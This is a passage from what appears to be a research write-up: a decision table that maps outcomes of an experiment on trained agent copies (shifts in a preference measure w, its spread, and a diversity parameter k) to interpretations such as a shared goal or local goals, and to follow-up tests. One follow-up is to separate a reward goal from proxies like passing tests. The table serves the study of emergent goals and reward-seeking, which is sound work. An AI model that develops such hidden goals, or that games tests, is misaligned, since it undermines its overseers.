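| The procedure cannot tell the reference agents apart | None | Repair the tests before analysing the other copies |
| k rises, and the interval for the change in w is narrow and includes zero | Skill explains the change in average choices over this range | Look for changes in spread, then train on more environments, in case a critical diversity lies above 64 |
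| k rises, and the interval for the change in w is wide | Undecided | Train copies from more shuffles |
| Average w moves away from zero, its sign is the same everywhere and its spread falls | A shared goal across the tested families | Open the held-back families, then separate reward from similar targets such as passing tests |
| Average w rises, but its sign differs between families and its spread grows | Stronger local goals | See whether each preference matches that of the most similar training environment |
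| w rises in every family, but its spread relative to the average stays the same | Stronger preferences, or an underestimate of k | Repeat the companion tests at other difficulty levels |
| Average w stays the same, but its spread falls | Preferences have become more alike without growing stronger on average | See whether they cluster around zero, which would mean that the copy has no clear preference |
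| w rises sharply in some runs and not at all in others | The outcome depends on the draw of environments or on the seed | Train several seeds on the same draw |
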